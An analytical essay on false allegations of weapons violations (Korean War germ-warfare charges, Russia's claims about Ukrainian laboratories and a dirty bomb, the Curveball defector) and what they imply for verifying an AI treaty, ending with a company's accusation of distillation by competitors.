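North Korea first accused the United States of spreading smallpox in May 1951. The main campaign of accusations began on 22 February 1952, when its foreign minister said that American aircraft had dropped insects carrying plague, cholera and other diseases. China backed the charge two days later and eventually claimed that 955 flights had spread germs over its north-east in about a month. Leitenberg (2019) points out in *False Allegations of U.S. Biological Weapons Use during the Korean War* that neither country ever claimed to have shot down an aircraft carrying germs.

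Scientists outside the communist bloc objected that insects dropped on the winter snow would have frozen, that some of the insects could not carry the germs found with them, and that the diseases were already common in the region. According to Leitenberg, the only biological agent the United States produced during the war was wheat rust, which attacks crops, not people.

But people who heard the charge in 1952 had reason to take it seriously. Japan had used germ weapons in China during the Second World War, and the United States had given immunity to the officers responsible in exchange for their research. Washington had not ratified the Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons. Its policy was to use them only in retaliation, but American officials kept quiet about that policy throughout the Korean War.

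The accusers also had witnesses. Leitenberg counts about 25 captured American airmen who confessed to germ warfare, while *On ‘modified human agents’* counts Colonel Frank Schwable and 35 others. Of the evidence in these three cases, the confessions most resemble planted insider reports, because the men had flown for the accused air force and their captors induced them to speak. The confessions combined extensive technical detail with phrases from Chinese propaganda.

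All the airmen retracted their confessions after they went home. Lieutenant Kenneth Enoch, who had written eight pages about dropping germ bombs, called his confession "absolutely false" in 1955. *After cover-ups, truth out on US germ warfare* (Zhao, 2022), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily that upholds the charge, notes that military cameras were filming him when he retracted it. Enoch made one statement as a prisoner and the other in front of his own armed forces, so neither proves much without other evidence. Inspectors who want honest accounts from insiders need to interview them where neither the accusing state nor the accused state can punish them.

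### Investigators chosen by the accusers

A delegation from a Soviet-backed lawyers' association visited North Korea and China in March 1952. A scientific commission convened by the World Peace Council, a Soviet front organisation, followed that summer. Its leader was Joseph Needham, an eminent British biochemist and Marxist who had worked in China during the Second World War. The commission's 669-page report described 50 incidents. The lawyers had described 22, and the Chinese government and media more than 1,100.

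The commission did no fieldwork and relied on what Chinese officials showed it. When someone asked Needham what proof he had that certain plague samples came from a swarm of voles, he replied, "None. We accepted the word of the Chinese scientists." *Seeing Cellular Debris, Remembering a Soviet Method* argues that close-up photographs of wings and antennae still made the accusations more believable, because they seemed too detailed for a government to have faked.

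The United States asked for an independent inquiry almost at once. On 4 March, Secretary of State Dean Acheson proposed that the International Committee of the Red Cross conduct it, and the Red Cross wrote to China and North Korea four times. It planned to send three Swiss investigators, two Indians and a Pakistani. Neither government replied directly, and the Red Cross abandoned the effort on 30 April. China and North Korea also turned down the World Health Organization's offer to help fight epidemics. China said that such investigators would only collect intelligence on how well the germs had worked.

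Moscow helped with the refusals. *Deceiving the Deceivers* cites records that Weathersby read in the Russian foreign ministry's archive. In March 1952, before North Korea asked for advice, deputy foreign minister Andrei Gromyko had officials check the Geneva Conventions' rules on investigating alleged violations. They told him that the warring parties were supposed to investigate for themselves, so North Korea could refuse the Red Cross. In April, the ministry sent Stalin a draft reply rejecting the World Health Organization's offer.

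In July, the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for a Red Cross investigation, which the other ten members supported. The United States then proposed that the Council presume the charges false because the accusers would not allow an impartial investigation. Nine members voted in favor, and the Soviet Union vetoed that resolution too. An AI treaty could likewise presume a charge false if the accuser blocks an investigation of it, just as it might presume guilt if the accused state refuses inspection. It would need an exception for accusers protecting a real informant.

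On 7 April 1953, a month after Stalin's death, the Soviet Union offered to withdraw the allegations if the United States dropped its latest proposal for a UN inquiry. The General Assembly approved the inquiry anyway, 51 to 5. China and North Korea would not cooperate, and the UN abandoned the inquiry in July.

### The Soviet documents and their critics

In January 1998, the Japanese newspaper Sankei Shimbun published excerpts from twelve Soviet documents about the affair. In one, from May 1953, the Soviet leadership told Mao Zedong, "The accusations against the Americans were fictitious", and recommended that he drop them. In others, Soviet officials who had served in North Korea described helping to fake the evidence. They and the North Koreans had set up false plague areas and obtained plague and cholera bacteria for these areas. When the scientists visited, Soviet advisers set off explosions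 nearby to frighten them into leaving. According to a memorandum by Lavrentiy Beria, then head of the security services, the people behind the fraud had also infected two Koreans awaiting execution.

These documents have obvious weaknesses. Someone copied them by hand in the Russian Presidential Archive, so historians had no seals or signatures to examine. Beria had gathered the officials' statements to ruin a rival in the power struggle after Stalin's death, and Soviet security officers often extracted false testimony. Weathersby acknowledges both problems but still considers the documents credible, because their contents are too intricate to forge easily and the whole Soviet leadership acted on them by ending the campaign.

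Endicott and Hagerman (1998), in *Twelve Newly Released Soviet-era 'Documents' and allegations of U.S. germ warfare*, reply that two fake sites would not show that every site was fake. They cite Chinese army records of plague in 13 places in February and March 1952. They also note that Soviet diplomats repeated the charge at the UN in October 1953, after Beria's fall. These are fair objections to relying on the twelve documents alone. But plague had long been endemic in Manchuria, which Chinese troops crossed on their way to Korea, so an outbreak would not show that the Americans had caused it. The Soviet government could also have repeated the charge knowing it was false.

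Later evidence makes it much harder to doubt that the allegations were fabricated. *China's False Allegations of the Use of Biological Weapons* (Leitenberg, 2016) describes records from a Russian state archive confirming that Soviet leaders discussed the allegations on 24 April 1953, the date on one of the hand-copied documents. It also discusses a memoir by Wu Zhili, who ran the Chinese army's health service in Korea. Wu wrote the memoir in 1997, and a Chinese journal published it in 2013, after his death.

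Wu recalled that Chinese troops reported insects in the snow on 29 January 1952 and that headquarters told every unit to report similar finds. His staff found no plague, no cholera and no suspicious deaths. When he said so, the Chinese commander, Peng Dehuai, called him an American agent. Wu kept his job and went along with the campaign. One of his assistants later made a five-day trip to fetch two tubes of plague bacteria, because the visiting scientists would expect to see samples.

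Wu's account also weakens a newer argument, made in a CounterPunch article (2021), that intercepted messages in files released by the CIA corroborate the alleged germ attacks. Units with orders to report suspicious insects would have sent such messages whether or not anyone had attacked them. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, an article for the treaty's centenary, reports that, according to the most recent scholarship, the allegations were fabricated, though the controversy persists.

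### What the accusers wanted in Korea

There is written evidence of North Korea's intent. A Soviet medical adviser recalled that the North Korean government thought the charge was necessary to compromise the Americans. In June 1953, the senior official Pak Chang-ok told a Soviet diplomat that he and his colleagues had expected the campaign to help the struggle against American imperialism. But the adviser also thought the North Koreans seriously believed what China told them about the attacks.

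China's motive is less certain. Weathersby thinks nervous field commanders made an honest mistake, and that Mao kept the campaign going for its propaganda value after learning the truth. Leitenberg suspects someone planned the fraud from the start. He cites a Hungarian war correspondent who heard that North Korean peasants had blamed Chinese soldiers for putting packets of insects in the snow. Wu called the affair a "false alarm", but Leitenberg thinks this can be true only of the first week or so. If Weathersby is right, a state can turn an honest mistake into a lie by refusing to correct it, so AI treaty inspectors should watch for that as well as for claims that were false from the start.

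The accusers got enormous publicity. The Soviet press devoted a quarter of its coverage to the charge for a month, and millions of people marched in protest. Soviet leaders later concluded that the campaign had damaged their country's prestige, though Beria had a personal reason to press that view. The United States made the accusers' work easier by doing little for a year after the Red Cross failed to gain access, and by never producing a serious scientific rebuttal.

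### Russia's complaint about Ukrainian laboratories

Russia had complained for years about American support for laboratories in former Soviet states. After it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, it claimed to have found evidence of a weapons programme there. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need Biological Verification and Attribution Tools to Combat Disinformation* describes the sites as disease laboratories run by Ukrainian scientists with support from the US Defense Department.

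In June, Russia requested a formal consultative meeting under the Biological Weapons Convention. States had held only one before, in 1997, when Cuba accused the United States of spreading a crop pest. According to Lentzos in *Biological weapon allegations*, Russia's case at the September meeting rested on an American patent, germ collections that it thought had little to do with Ukraine's common diseases, a Turkish drone that could spray more than 20 litres of aerosol, and American funding. None of this could distinguish a weapons programme from peaceful work. The convention permits dangerous germs for peaceful purposes without saying how much of each a laboratory may keep, so inspectors would have had to judge what the germs were for.

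Ninety states attended, and only Russia alleged an outright violation. Eight others, including China, supported its use of the procedure or said it had raised questions that needed answers. Forty-two rejected the allegations, 12 took neither side and 25 submitted no written statement. The meeting still ended without a finding, because a finding required consensus and both the accusing and accused states took part. The Trench's *Russia's apoplexy over biological research* calls this a fundamental flaw in the procedure. The consensus rule in MIRI's draft has the same flaw.

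On 24 October, Russia filed a complaint with the Security Council under Article VI of the convention, which lets a member ask the Council to act on an alleged breach. It was the first complaint ever made under that article. Lentzos found that Russia's dossier of about 310 pages contained the same information as its September case. Russia also submitted a draft resolution to set up a commission of all 15 Council members, which would have included Russia and the United States but not Ukraine. The draft gave the commission until 30 November to report but did not specify who would lead it or how it would gather evidence.

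When the Council voted on 2 November, Russia and China were in favour, the United States, Britain and France were against, and the other ten members abstained. The resolution needed nine votes in favour, so the abstentions were enough to defeat it without a veto. In the speeches summarised in the United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint Concerning Non-Compliance* (2022), four of the abstainers, Ireland, Albania, Norway and Mexico, faulted Russia's evidence. Norway also objected that Russia had drafted the resolution on its own complaint. The United Arab Emirates was more concerned about setting a careless precedent, and China argued that Russia's questions remained unanswered.

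The Council was probably right to refuse such a poorly designed inquiry, but its refusal left nobody to check the laboratories. UN officials said they knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine, but admitted they had neither the mandate nor the technical capacity to investigate. Russia objected that they were relying on Ukraine's own declarations. The convention has no inspectors of its own, partly because the United States pulled out of negotiations on a verification system in 2001.

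Russia kept pressing its accusations after the inconclusive result. At the convention's review conference a few weeks later, its delegation showed a short film about the laboratories. It also kept saying that the United States had refused to answer its questions, although the American answers were on a public UN website. The Federation of American Scientists thinks the lack of consensus in September helped Russia continue its campaign. Few governments were persuaded by Russia's claims.

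The evidence about Russia's motive is indirect. Russia resubmitted material that other states had already rejected and, according to an unofficial account in The Trench, did not take up suggestions for a clearer mandate. Quinn (2022), in *Russia Loses Bid for UN Probe of Ukraine, United States*, quotes the American ambassador's reply that Russia had taken part in this kind of cooperation for nearly two decades. If so, Russian officials had good reason to know what the laboratories did. This suggests that Russia cared more about publicity than about finding the truth, but a government that sincerely distrusted the United States might have acted much the same way.

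### Ukraine invites the inspectors

In October 2022, Russia claimed that Ukraine intended to build a dirty bomb and explode it on Ukrainian soil. Ukraine responded by asking the IAEA to send inspectors. On 25 October, the agency said it would inspect two sites, and it later added a third. The sites were a nuclear research institute in Kyiv, a uranium plant in Zhovti Vody and a rocket factory in Dnipro. The Jerusalem Post reported that Russia had mentioned all three.

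The inspections had begun by 31 October and were over by 3 November. IAEA (2022) reported that its inspectors had unfettered access and found no indications of undeclared nuclear activities or materials. They also took environmental samples for laboratory analysis, so the agency based this first finding on the results it had at the time.

The finding did not cover everything Russia had alleged. Inspectors can search a building for nuclear material, but they cannot show that nobody in the country is planning an attack. Someone could also make a dirty bomb with a radioactive source from a hospital or factory that the inspectors never visited. Finding nothing was therefore strong evidence about the three sites but weak evidence about the country as a whole. But Russia had chosen the sites itself, so it could not easily claim that the inspectors had looked in the wrong places.

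Some Ukrainian and Western officials suspected that Russia wanted cover for setting off a dirty bomb and blaming Kyiv. No such explosion followed, which might mean that the suspicion was wrong or that the publicity deterred Russia. President Vladimir Putin called for the inspections himself on 27 October, according to Interfax's *IAEA inspection finds no sign of unregistered nuclear activity*. The IAEA had already announced them, so his call is weak evidence that he believed the charge.

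### Why the nuclear answer came so quickly

Russia made both the laboratory and dirty-bomb charges against Ukraine during the same war. The Security Council rejected the laboratory complaint on 2 November, and the IAEA reported on the three nuclear sites the next day. Hostility between Russia and Ukraine therefore cannot explain why only the dirty-bomb charge got an independent answer.

The main difference is that the IAEA already had trained nuclear inspectors, laboratories and established methods, whereas the Security Council would have had to set up a biological investigation from scratch. Ukraine also controlled the three nuclear sites, so it could let the inspectors in without a vote. In Korea, the accusers controlled the places where the germs had supposedly fallen, so the United States could not open them to anyone.

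The nuclear charge was also easier to test than the biological one. Inspectors' instruments can identify nuclear material, which should not be in an ordinary building. A disease laboratory normally holds dangerous germs, so finding them there would not by itself show a violation. A charge about 1,000 undeclared chips at a known address would be more like the nuclear case, while a charge about forbidden training in a declared data centre would be closer to the biological one.

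### Could an accused state do the same under an AI treaty?

Suppose our engineer's report is false. The accused government could invite the inspectorate into the building the same day, before the Executive Council met. An early invitation would prevent weeks of speculation that could help the accuser, and it would be more convincing than a denial because the government would have to let outsiders into a secret site. Ukraine, for example, let foreign inspectors into a rocket factory during a war.

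A guilty government could also invite inspectors in, either after moving the chips out or to a building that had never held any. Inspectors should give weight to an invitation only if they can arrive quickly, watch the exits and choose which rooms to enter. Even then, the accuser could name a second building a week later, and a state that had opened the first would look especially guilty if it refused to open the second.

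An accused state can open to inspectors only the places it controls. In 1952, an American official suggested asking the UN to send Swedish or Indian medical officers, who were already serving in South Korea, to confirm that the UN forces had no chemical munitions. Leitenberg found no record that senior officials seriously considered this kind of response. Such a visit might have helped, but it could not have settled what had happened in North Korea. AI companies can rent chips abroad, so if a company were accused over a foreign data centre, its government would need the host country to let inspectors in.

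## What do Curveball and the Iraqi exile defectors show?

In 2022, Russia could not persuade the Security Council to investigate its allegations about Ukrainian laboratories. Twenty years earlier, an Iraqi asylum seeker in Germany helped convince the United States that Iraq was making germ weapons in mobile plants. Investigators never found any such plants, and the CIA did not get to question him until a year after the American invasion.

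Rafid Ahmed Alwan, better known by his code name, Curveball, was a fabricator, though the American inquiries found no sponsor behind him. Prados (2007), in *The Record on Curveball*, collected the declassified documents and noted that most of the file was still secret. Official investigators saw more of it. President George W. Bush appointed a commission under the judge Laurence Silberman and the former senator Charles Robb. In 2005 it found the intelligence agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *Commission Slams WMD Intelligence*. The Senate's intelligence committee published its own findings in 2004 and 2006.

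### The man and his story

Alwan arrived in Munich from North Africa in November 1999 and applied for political asylum. Officials interviewed him as a matter of routine. He told Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, that he was a chemical engineer who had worked on a secret programme to make germ weapons in mobile plants. He said Iraq had several of these plants and that one had been operating since 1997. He also said that an accident in 1998 had killed 12 workers while he was at the site. The BND passed its accounts of the interviews to the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001.

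American analysts had some reason to believe Curveball. They had badly underestimated Iraq's biological programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and learned its true size only in 1995. UN inspectors had found Iraqi military documents that discussed mobile fermentation, and mobile plants would explain why nobody had seen one. After the inspectors left in 1998, the CIA had no human sources of its own in Iraq, according to PBS's (2004) report on the Senate committee's findings.

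The analysts grew more certain over time. In December 2000, they wrote that a single credible source suggested Iraq had made biological agents, but that they could not confirm it. By October 2001, they judged that Iraq was still producing at least three agents. In October 2002, they declared with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons, though Curveball's reports were by then at least a year old. This judgment appeared in a National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies' most authoritative kind of joint assessment.

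Curveball influenced assessments even on subjects where he claimed no inside knowledge. One analyst told the commission that much of the agencies' confidence about Iraq's chemical weapons came from their confidence about its biological weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*.

On 5 February 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell told the Security Council about an Iraqi's "eye-witness account" of the mobile plants, which he said other sources had corroborated. He showed drawings of the plants and described the fatal accident. Curveball was the main source for the drawings and the description. After the invasion in March, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched the country for weapons, concluded that Iraq had got rid of its germ weapons in 1991 and 1992. It found no evidence of mobile plants.

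### Why nobody tested the story

The BND told the Americans that Curveball would refuse to speak to them and that he knew no English. One American did meet him before the war, a Defense Department official working at the CIA who went in May 2000 to check whether he showed physical signs of having survived the accident or of vaccination against germ weapons. The result was inconclusive, but the official noticed that Curveball seemed to have a hangover and spoke excellent English, so at least one of the BND's reasons for refusing access was untrue.

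The DIA could have looked into Curveball's background without meeting him. But it saw its role as passing reports along, and left the checking to the analysts who read them. They could judge only whether his account was consistent and technically possible. American contractors confirmed that a plant built to his description would work, but that was not evidence that Iraq had built one.

The analysts did not have Curveball's actual words either. He spoke in Arabic and English, the Germans wrote up the interviews in German, and the DIA translated those reports into English. According to Prados, the BND would not give the CIA the original transcripts. After so many steps, a guess can easily be reported as an observation. Orton (2019), in *The Intelligence Value of the Iraqi National Congress*, describes how this happened to another Iraqi defector, who was careful to say when he was unsure. He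 made some guesses about suspected weapons sites, and analysts' extrapolations from them then circulated as his claims.

The CIA's weapons analysts also had a stake in Curveball, because rejecting him would have meant rejecting the conclusion they had based on him in the 2002 estimate. They were already used to explaining away contrary evidence. In 2001, two foreign intelligence services noticed that satellite images of one site showed a wall across the path that he said the mobile plants used. The analysts dismissed this, speculating that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to fool the satellites. In a memorandum for a senior policymaker, the CIA even wrote that UN inspectors' years of fruitless searches for the plants "indicate they are well hidden", reasoning that prevented any failed search from counting against Curveball's claims.

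Whether politicians made this worse is disputed. The commission found no evidence that they had pressed analysts to change their judgements, but it described a working environment that did not encourage scepticism. Senator Jay Rockefeller, the committee's senior Democrat, disagreed. In a speech to the Senate, *Intelligence Committee Phase II Report* (Rockefeller, 2006), he said that policymakers had put analysts under pressure by repeatedly asking them the same questions.

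### The warnings

In April 2002, a second foreign intelligence service told the CIA that parts of Curveball's behaviour were "typical of individuals we would normally assess as fabricators", though it still thought much of what he said was true. That autumn, Tyler Drumheller, who ran the CIA's European division, had lunch with a BND representative. By Drumheller's account, the German called Curveball crazy, said he might be a fabricator, and added that the BND would deny all this in public to avoid embarrassment.

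An assistant to John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, called a meeting for 19 December, where Drumheller's colleague Margaret Henoch argued about Curveball with one of the weapons analysts. She pointed out that his information had improved while he needed help to settle in Germany and had declined once he had permission to stay. The analyst replied that Curveball's reports were detailed, technically accurate and supported by another source. The assistant deferred to the analyst as the expert on the case, then wrote that the agencies had judged Curveball credible after "an exhaustive review".

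The next day, the CIA received a letter from the BND's president. He again refused to let Americans meet Curveball, though the BND agreed that they could use Curveball's information publicly if they protected him. George Tenet, the CIA's director, says he never saw the letter. On 27 January 2003, the CIA's Berlin station warned headquarters that the Germans had been unable to verify Curveball's reports.

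Drumheller says that he also warned his superiors in person. They remember it differently:

| Occasion | Drumheller's account | The reply |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2002 | The BND representative told him that Curveball might be a fabricator | Tenet writes that the representative later denied this and recalled warning only that nobody could verify a single source |
| Late January 2003 | He told McLaughlin, who answered, "Oh my! I hope that's not true" | McLaughlin has no memory of the conversation, and his calendar does not show it |
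| 4 February 2003 | He told Tenet by telephone that the German material had problems | Tenet says he had called only to ask for a telephone number |

McLaughlin makes a fair point that if a German official called Curveball a possible fabricator in the autumn, Drumheller's division should have put that in a formal notice at once, perhaps before the estimate came out. But Prados finds the denials by Tenet and McLaughlin hard to reconcile with the other evidence. The commission was confident that McLaughlin had heard the doubts in some form, but less sure that he had heard the details. It noticed that officials softened their criticism when they wrote it down and as they passed it up the CIA, and it found no evidence that anyone told Powell about the doubts.

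Whichever side is right, the doubts and the reports moved through the government separately, so Powell could receive the reports without the doubts. The day before the speech, a CIA official who expected the war to go ahead wrote in an email that "we owe somebody a sentence or two of warning". The Los Angeles Times' *CIA Was Warned About Defector's Unreliability* found no evidence that anyone gave a warning.

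Careless wording further hid the problem. In the estimate, the agencies described Curveball as a defector whom they had "deemed credible". They apparently meant that his account was technically plausible, but most readers would have taken it to mean that he was trustworthy. MIRI's draft treaty does not define "credible", so its inspectors could make the same mistake.

### How one source became four

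Powell could say that other sources had corroborated Curveball because analysts had counted four people who described mobile plants.

| Source | Reports on mobile plants | What became of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Curveball | Almost 100 | The CIA and the DIA withdrew his reports in May 2004 |
| A second asylum seeker | One, in June 2001 | He contradicted it in October 2003 |
| An Iraqi major whom exiles had supplied | One, in early 2002 | The DIA declared him a fabricator in May 2002 |
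| A fourth source | One, about units on trucks and railway cars | The Iraq Survey Group found no evidence of such units |

In the estimate, the agencies attributed the claim to several sources, and a reader could not have known that one man had supplied nearly all the material.

An example with invented numbers shows how much those extra sources can matter. Suppose analysts put the chance that mobile plants exist at 20%, and a report like Curveball's is four times as likely to reach them if the plants exist as if they do not. The odds start at 1 to 4, and the first report multiplies them by four, which makes them even, or 50%. Four independent reports of the same quality would raise the odds to 64 to 1, or about 98%. If three of the four turn out to be worthless, the analysts should go back to 50%, and if the last one does too, they should go back to 20%.

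The multiplication is valid only if the reports are independent. Two people who repeat the same rumour, or who were coached by the same group, should count as one source. Rumour was a problem with reports about Salman Pak, a camp near Baghdad where Iraq was said to train foreign terrorists. After the invasion, the DIA learned that ordinary Iraqis commonly believed this, and it warned that fabricators could easily have presented the hearsay as knowledge.

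A source may also choose who corroborates his account. One defector who described the camp at Salman Pak gave American officials the address and telephone number of a former Iraqi captain who, he said, would confirm his story. The captain confirmed parts of it, and some of what the two men said about the camp may well have been true. But an accuser who planted one engineer to make a false allegation about an AI company could have him refer inspectors to a second. Inspectors would learn more by choosing for themselves which of the engineer's colleagues to interview.

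### The major whom the agencies forgot

The major came from the Iraqi National Congress (INC), a coalition of exiles under Ahmad Chalabi that wanted the United States to overthrow Saddam. The INC introduced him to the DIA, which first questioned him in February 2002. He said that Iraq had decided in 1996 to build mobile germ laboratories to evade inspectors. He passed a polygraph, according to The Vindicator's *Source wasn't trusted*.

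The DIA nevertheless became suspicious. A foreign service had interviewed the major in December 2001 and found him unreliable. In March, against the DIA's express instructions, he took part in a media event that the INC had arranged, and the agency broke off contact. In May it issued a fabrication notice, a formal warning to other agencies that a source may be lying. It believed the INC had coached him.

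The DIA caught this fabricator within three months, but it did not withdraw his report or attach the warning notice to it. To know that the report was suspect, an analyst had to remember the notice and realise that it concerned the same man, whom the report did not clearly identify. By July 2002, analysts were using his claim again. Parry (2015), in *America's Chalabi Legacy*, a hostile opinion piece that quotes the Senate committee at length, says that the major appeared in five CIA assessments as well as the October estimate. Powell also used him in his speech. When the committee's staff asked how that had happened, a CIA analyst who had worked on the speech answered, "we lost the thread of concern".

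A DIA official who knew about the notice attended the meetings on 2 and 3 February where officials checked Powell's speech, but he did not realise that the information under discussion came from the major. The DIA later began attaching such notices electronically to the reports they concern, and an AI inspectorate could adopt this simple remedy from its first day.

The INC supplied another source for the estimate, a defector who described a new building and linked it to a revived nuclear programme. The Iraq Survey Group later found no sign of nuclear work there. Kerr's *Senate Intel Panel Releases Two Iraq Reports* recounts that the CIA and the DIA came to believe the man had never visited the building, and that some officials suspected someone else had given him the details. He resembles a planted insider more closely than Curveball does because the CIA concluded that the INC was directing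 him, although the INC was an exile group and not a state.

Direct questioning exposed one INC source almost at once. He arrived in early February 2003, presented as a nuclear engineer, but could not discuss advanced mathematics and described types of reactor that do not exist. According to Orton, he kept going to the bathroom when the questions became difficult and came back with new facts. On one of these visits he seemed to be reading notes. The DIA sent him away and circulated nothing he said. Curveball knew far more about chemistry than this man did about physics, but it also helped him that American interviewers could not ask him follow-up questions.

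### How much the exiles mattered

In *The Use by the Intelligence Community of Information* (2006), the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded that the INC had tried to influence American policy by supplying false information through defectors, who were meant to convince Washington that Iraq had banned weapons and links to terrorists. According to Mazzetti's *C.I.A. Said to Find No Hussein Link to Terror Chief* (2006), five Republican members dissented, arguing that the INC's information had played little role before the war.

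Orton, who is sympathetic to the INC, sides with the dissenters. He quotes passages near the end of the committee's report saying that there was no sign of INC sources lying on purpose, and that the agencies would probably have reached the same judgement without the major. These passages contradict the committee's own conclusions, so they probably come from the dissenters' statement. But the second claim is plausible. The CIA's post-war reviews also found that the INC's sources had a negligible effect on the agencies' overall assessments. Analysts had almost 100 reports from Curveball, and would hardly have changed their minds if they had lost one from the major.

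The INC may therefore have tried hard to deceive the agencies and still had little effect on their conclusions. The major mattered mostly as support for Curveball's story. He allowed Powell to present that story as confirmed by others, and doubters inside the CIA had to argue against several apparent witnesses when there was really only one.

The dissenters' view also covers only what the INC gave to the intelligence agencies. Democrats on the committee cited a June 2002 memorandum in which the INC named officials in the offices of the defense secretary and the vice president as recipients of its information. In September 2002, the White House published a document that cited an INC defector on Iraq's weapons. Rockefeller complained that the Republican majority had voted down requests to investigate this direct route to policymakers. It is therefore still unclear how much the exiles influenced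 the politicians, as opposed to the analysts.

American agencies had warned repeatedly that hostile intelligence services had penetrated the INC, and Mazzetti names Iran's as one of them. Iran had fought a long war with Saddam and stood to gain from his fall, so it had a motive to plant stories through the exiles. The committee's published findings don't show that it did. The warning is still relevant to an AI treaty, because a state could secretly plant false allegations through an exile group by controlling just one member who recruits defectors.

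### Was anyone behind Curveball?

Suspicion fell on the INC early. In March 2004, The Washington Post reported that Curveball was related to a senior official in the group, according to Democracy Now!'s *Another Source of Faulty Iraq Intel Linked to INC* (2004). Orton says the relative was Curveball's brother, who worked as a bodyguard for Chalabi.

The official inquiries did not confirm the suspicion. Mazzetti reported that the Senate committee found too little evidence to tie Curveball to the INC. The commission accepted the CIA's conclusion that the group had not influenced or controlled what he said. The CIA had been feuding with Chalabi for years and would have benefited from blaming him for its own mistake, so its failure to find a link is fairly strong evidence that there was none.

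The CIA thought that Curveball had lied to win permanent asylum, and the timing that Henoch noticed fits this well. Curveball may also have wanted Saddam gone, as many exiles did, but that too would have been his own motive. The case shows that a false insider can deceive a powerful government for years, but not that any state has planted one, and it is little evidence of how often a state would try.

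An accuser could, however, copy the conditions under which Curveball succeeded. The people who relied on him had to go through a foreign intelligence service, which controlled what they could ask him. The CIA also had a legitimate reason to keep his identity secret, since officials feared that Iraq would kill his family there. Under MIRI's draft, a state could give an insider asylum and pass on her story, but refuse to let the inspectors speak to her for her own safety. The inspectors would then be in the same position as the CIA in 2002. The refusal might be honest, as the BND's probably was, but the inspectors could still choose to give little weight to the account of someone they had never met.

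The accuser would also need a receptive audience, which is harder to arrange. Curveball told American analysts what they already suspected. An AI inspectorate would include both friends of the target and members who distrusted it, so a planted report would probably be read with more hostility than his was.

### What would have exposed him sooner

Ordinary facts finally discredited Curveball. In the summer and autumn of 2003, CIA analysts in Iraq interviewed his former supervisors, friends and family. They learned that his employer had fired him in 1995, the year he said the secret programme began, and that he had spent much of the next four years abroad. The supposed designers of the mobile plants had never heard of him. In January 2004, the CIA obtained travel records confirming that he had been outside Iraq when the fatal accident supposedly happened. When CIA officers questioned him that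 March, he could not explain the wall.

Before the war, American officials demanded confirming evidence and believed they had it, because satellite images and published sources showed that certain buildings were where Curveball had said they were. Henoch objected that this proved only that Curveball had been there. Evidence confirms a story to the extent that it would be unlikely if the story were false, and the buildings would have stood in the same places whether or not Iraq was making germs in them.

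The engineer who reports 1,000 undeclared AI chips raises the same problem, since an ordinary data centre would also have guards and heavy power use. A chip seller's record of a delivery to that address would be much better evidence, provided the inspectors got it from the seller and not from her. They could also look for facts that would disprove her account, such as proof that she was working in another city at the time.

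People eager for confirmation can create it without meaning to. In spring 2003, American forces found two trailers in Iraq, and Curveball picked out components in photographs of them that resembled those he had described. In May, the CIA and the DIA published a paper presenting the trailers as mobile biological weapons plants. The trailers seemed to confirm Curveball's story, but he had helped identify them. The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that the trailers were almost certainly built to make hydrogen.

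Outsiders with no stake in an allegation may check the evidence faster. American agencies obtained papers in October 2002 that appeared to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger, and for months nobody examined whether they were genuine. When the IAEA received copies, it immediately recognised them as forgeries. The Los Angeles Times lists misspelled words, forged signatures and a reference to "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday.

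Checking a person is harder than checking a document, because the accused state often holds the records. The CIA's analysts could talk freely to Curveball's supervisors only because Saddam's government had fallen. If Iraq had produced the same supervisors in 2002 to swear that he was a liar, few people in Washington would have believed them. An AI company could delete a real engineer from its payroll and have her colleagues deny knowing her. Inspectors would do better to use records that the accused does not control, such as her bank statements or entry stamps from other countries.

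Even after it had the travel records, the CIA was slow to admit its mistake. Its managers worried about how a reversal would look, and some wanted to wait until the search of Iraq was over. According to the Los Angeles Times, when an analyst argued in late 2003 that Curveball had lied, his director accused him of "making waves" and the analyst had to leave the office. The CIA and the DIA withdrew the reports in May 2004, fourteen months after the invasion.

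## Who besides a rival state might fabricate a report?

Curveball apparently lied to win asylum, and no inquiry found a state behind him. Under an AI treaty, many other people and organisations would have their own reasons to invent a violation. The table lists the most likely fabricators and shows when each would get what it wanted.

| Who | What a false report could bring | When |
|---|---|---|
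| An AI company | A competitor's chips stand idle or its customers leave | During the inspection |
| An investor betting against the competitor | Its shares fall | When the news breaks |
| A seller of private intelligence | A fee | When the client accepts the report |
| An exile or opposition group | Pressure on the government it wants to overthrow | When other governments react |
| An opponent of the treaty | Doubt that the treaty works | When the charge becomes public |
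| An individual | Money, asylum or revenge | Often as soon as someone believes the story |

All of these actors could benefit before the inspectors finished, and they would keep most of that benefit even if the report was later found to be false. No AI inspectorate has existed yet, so the table is based on reasoning. Evidence about some of these motives comes from disputes between AI companies, the record of an Iranian exile group and an American programme that pays informants.

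### When the accuser is a competitor

An AI company might find it easier than a foreign intelligence service to fabricate a convincing report about a competitor. Engineers move between AI companies, so the accuser probably employs people who know the competitor's buildings and managers. Idle chips would do a large competitor little harm, so the accuser might gain more by scaring away its customers. A company caught lying would face lawsuits and lose customers of its own, so it would be safer making an accusation that it believed and that also served its interests.

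In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), the American company Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of extracting the capabilities of its model Claude through distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. The accusation suited Anthropic's interests. Developers routinely distill their own models, but Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China and said the three companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to get it. It counted more than 16 million exchanges, about 13 million of them by MiniMax and 3.4 million by Moonshot. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for only about 150,000, or 1%.

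Anthropic said it had traced the accounts through internet addresses, technical data attached to the requests and, in some cases, help from other companies that had seen the same activity. The data led to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

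Anthropic competes with these companies and supports American controls on chip exports. Some people had taken the Chinese companies' rapid progress as a sign that the controls were failing. Anthropic replied in the same post that much of the progress depended on capabilities taken from American models, and that taking them on this scale required advanced chips. The accusation therefore helped defend a policy the company already favoured.

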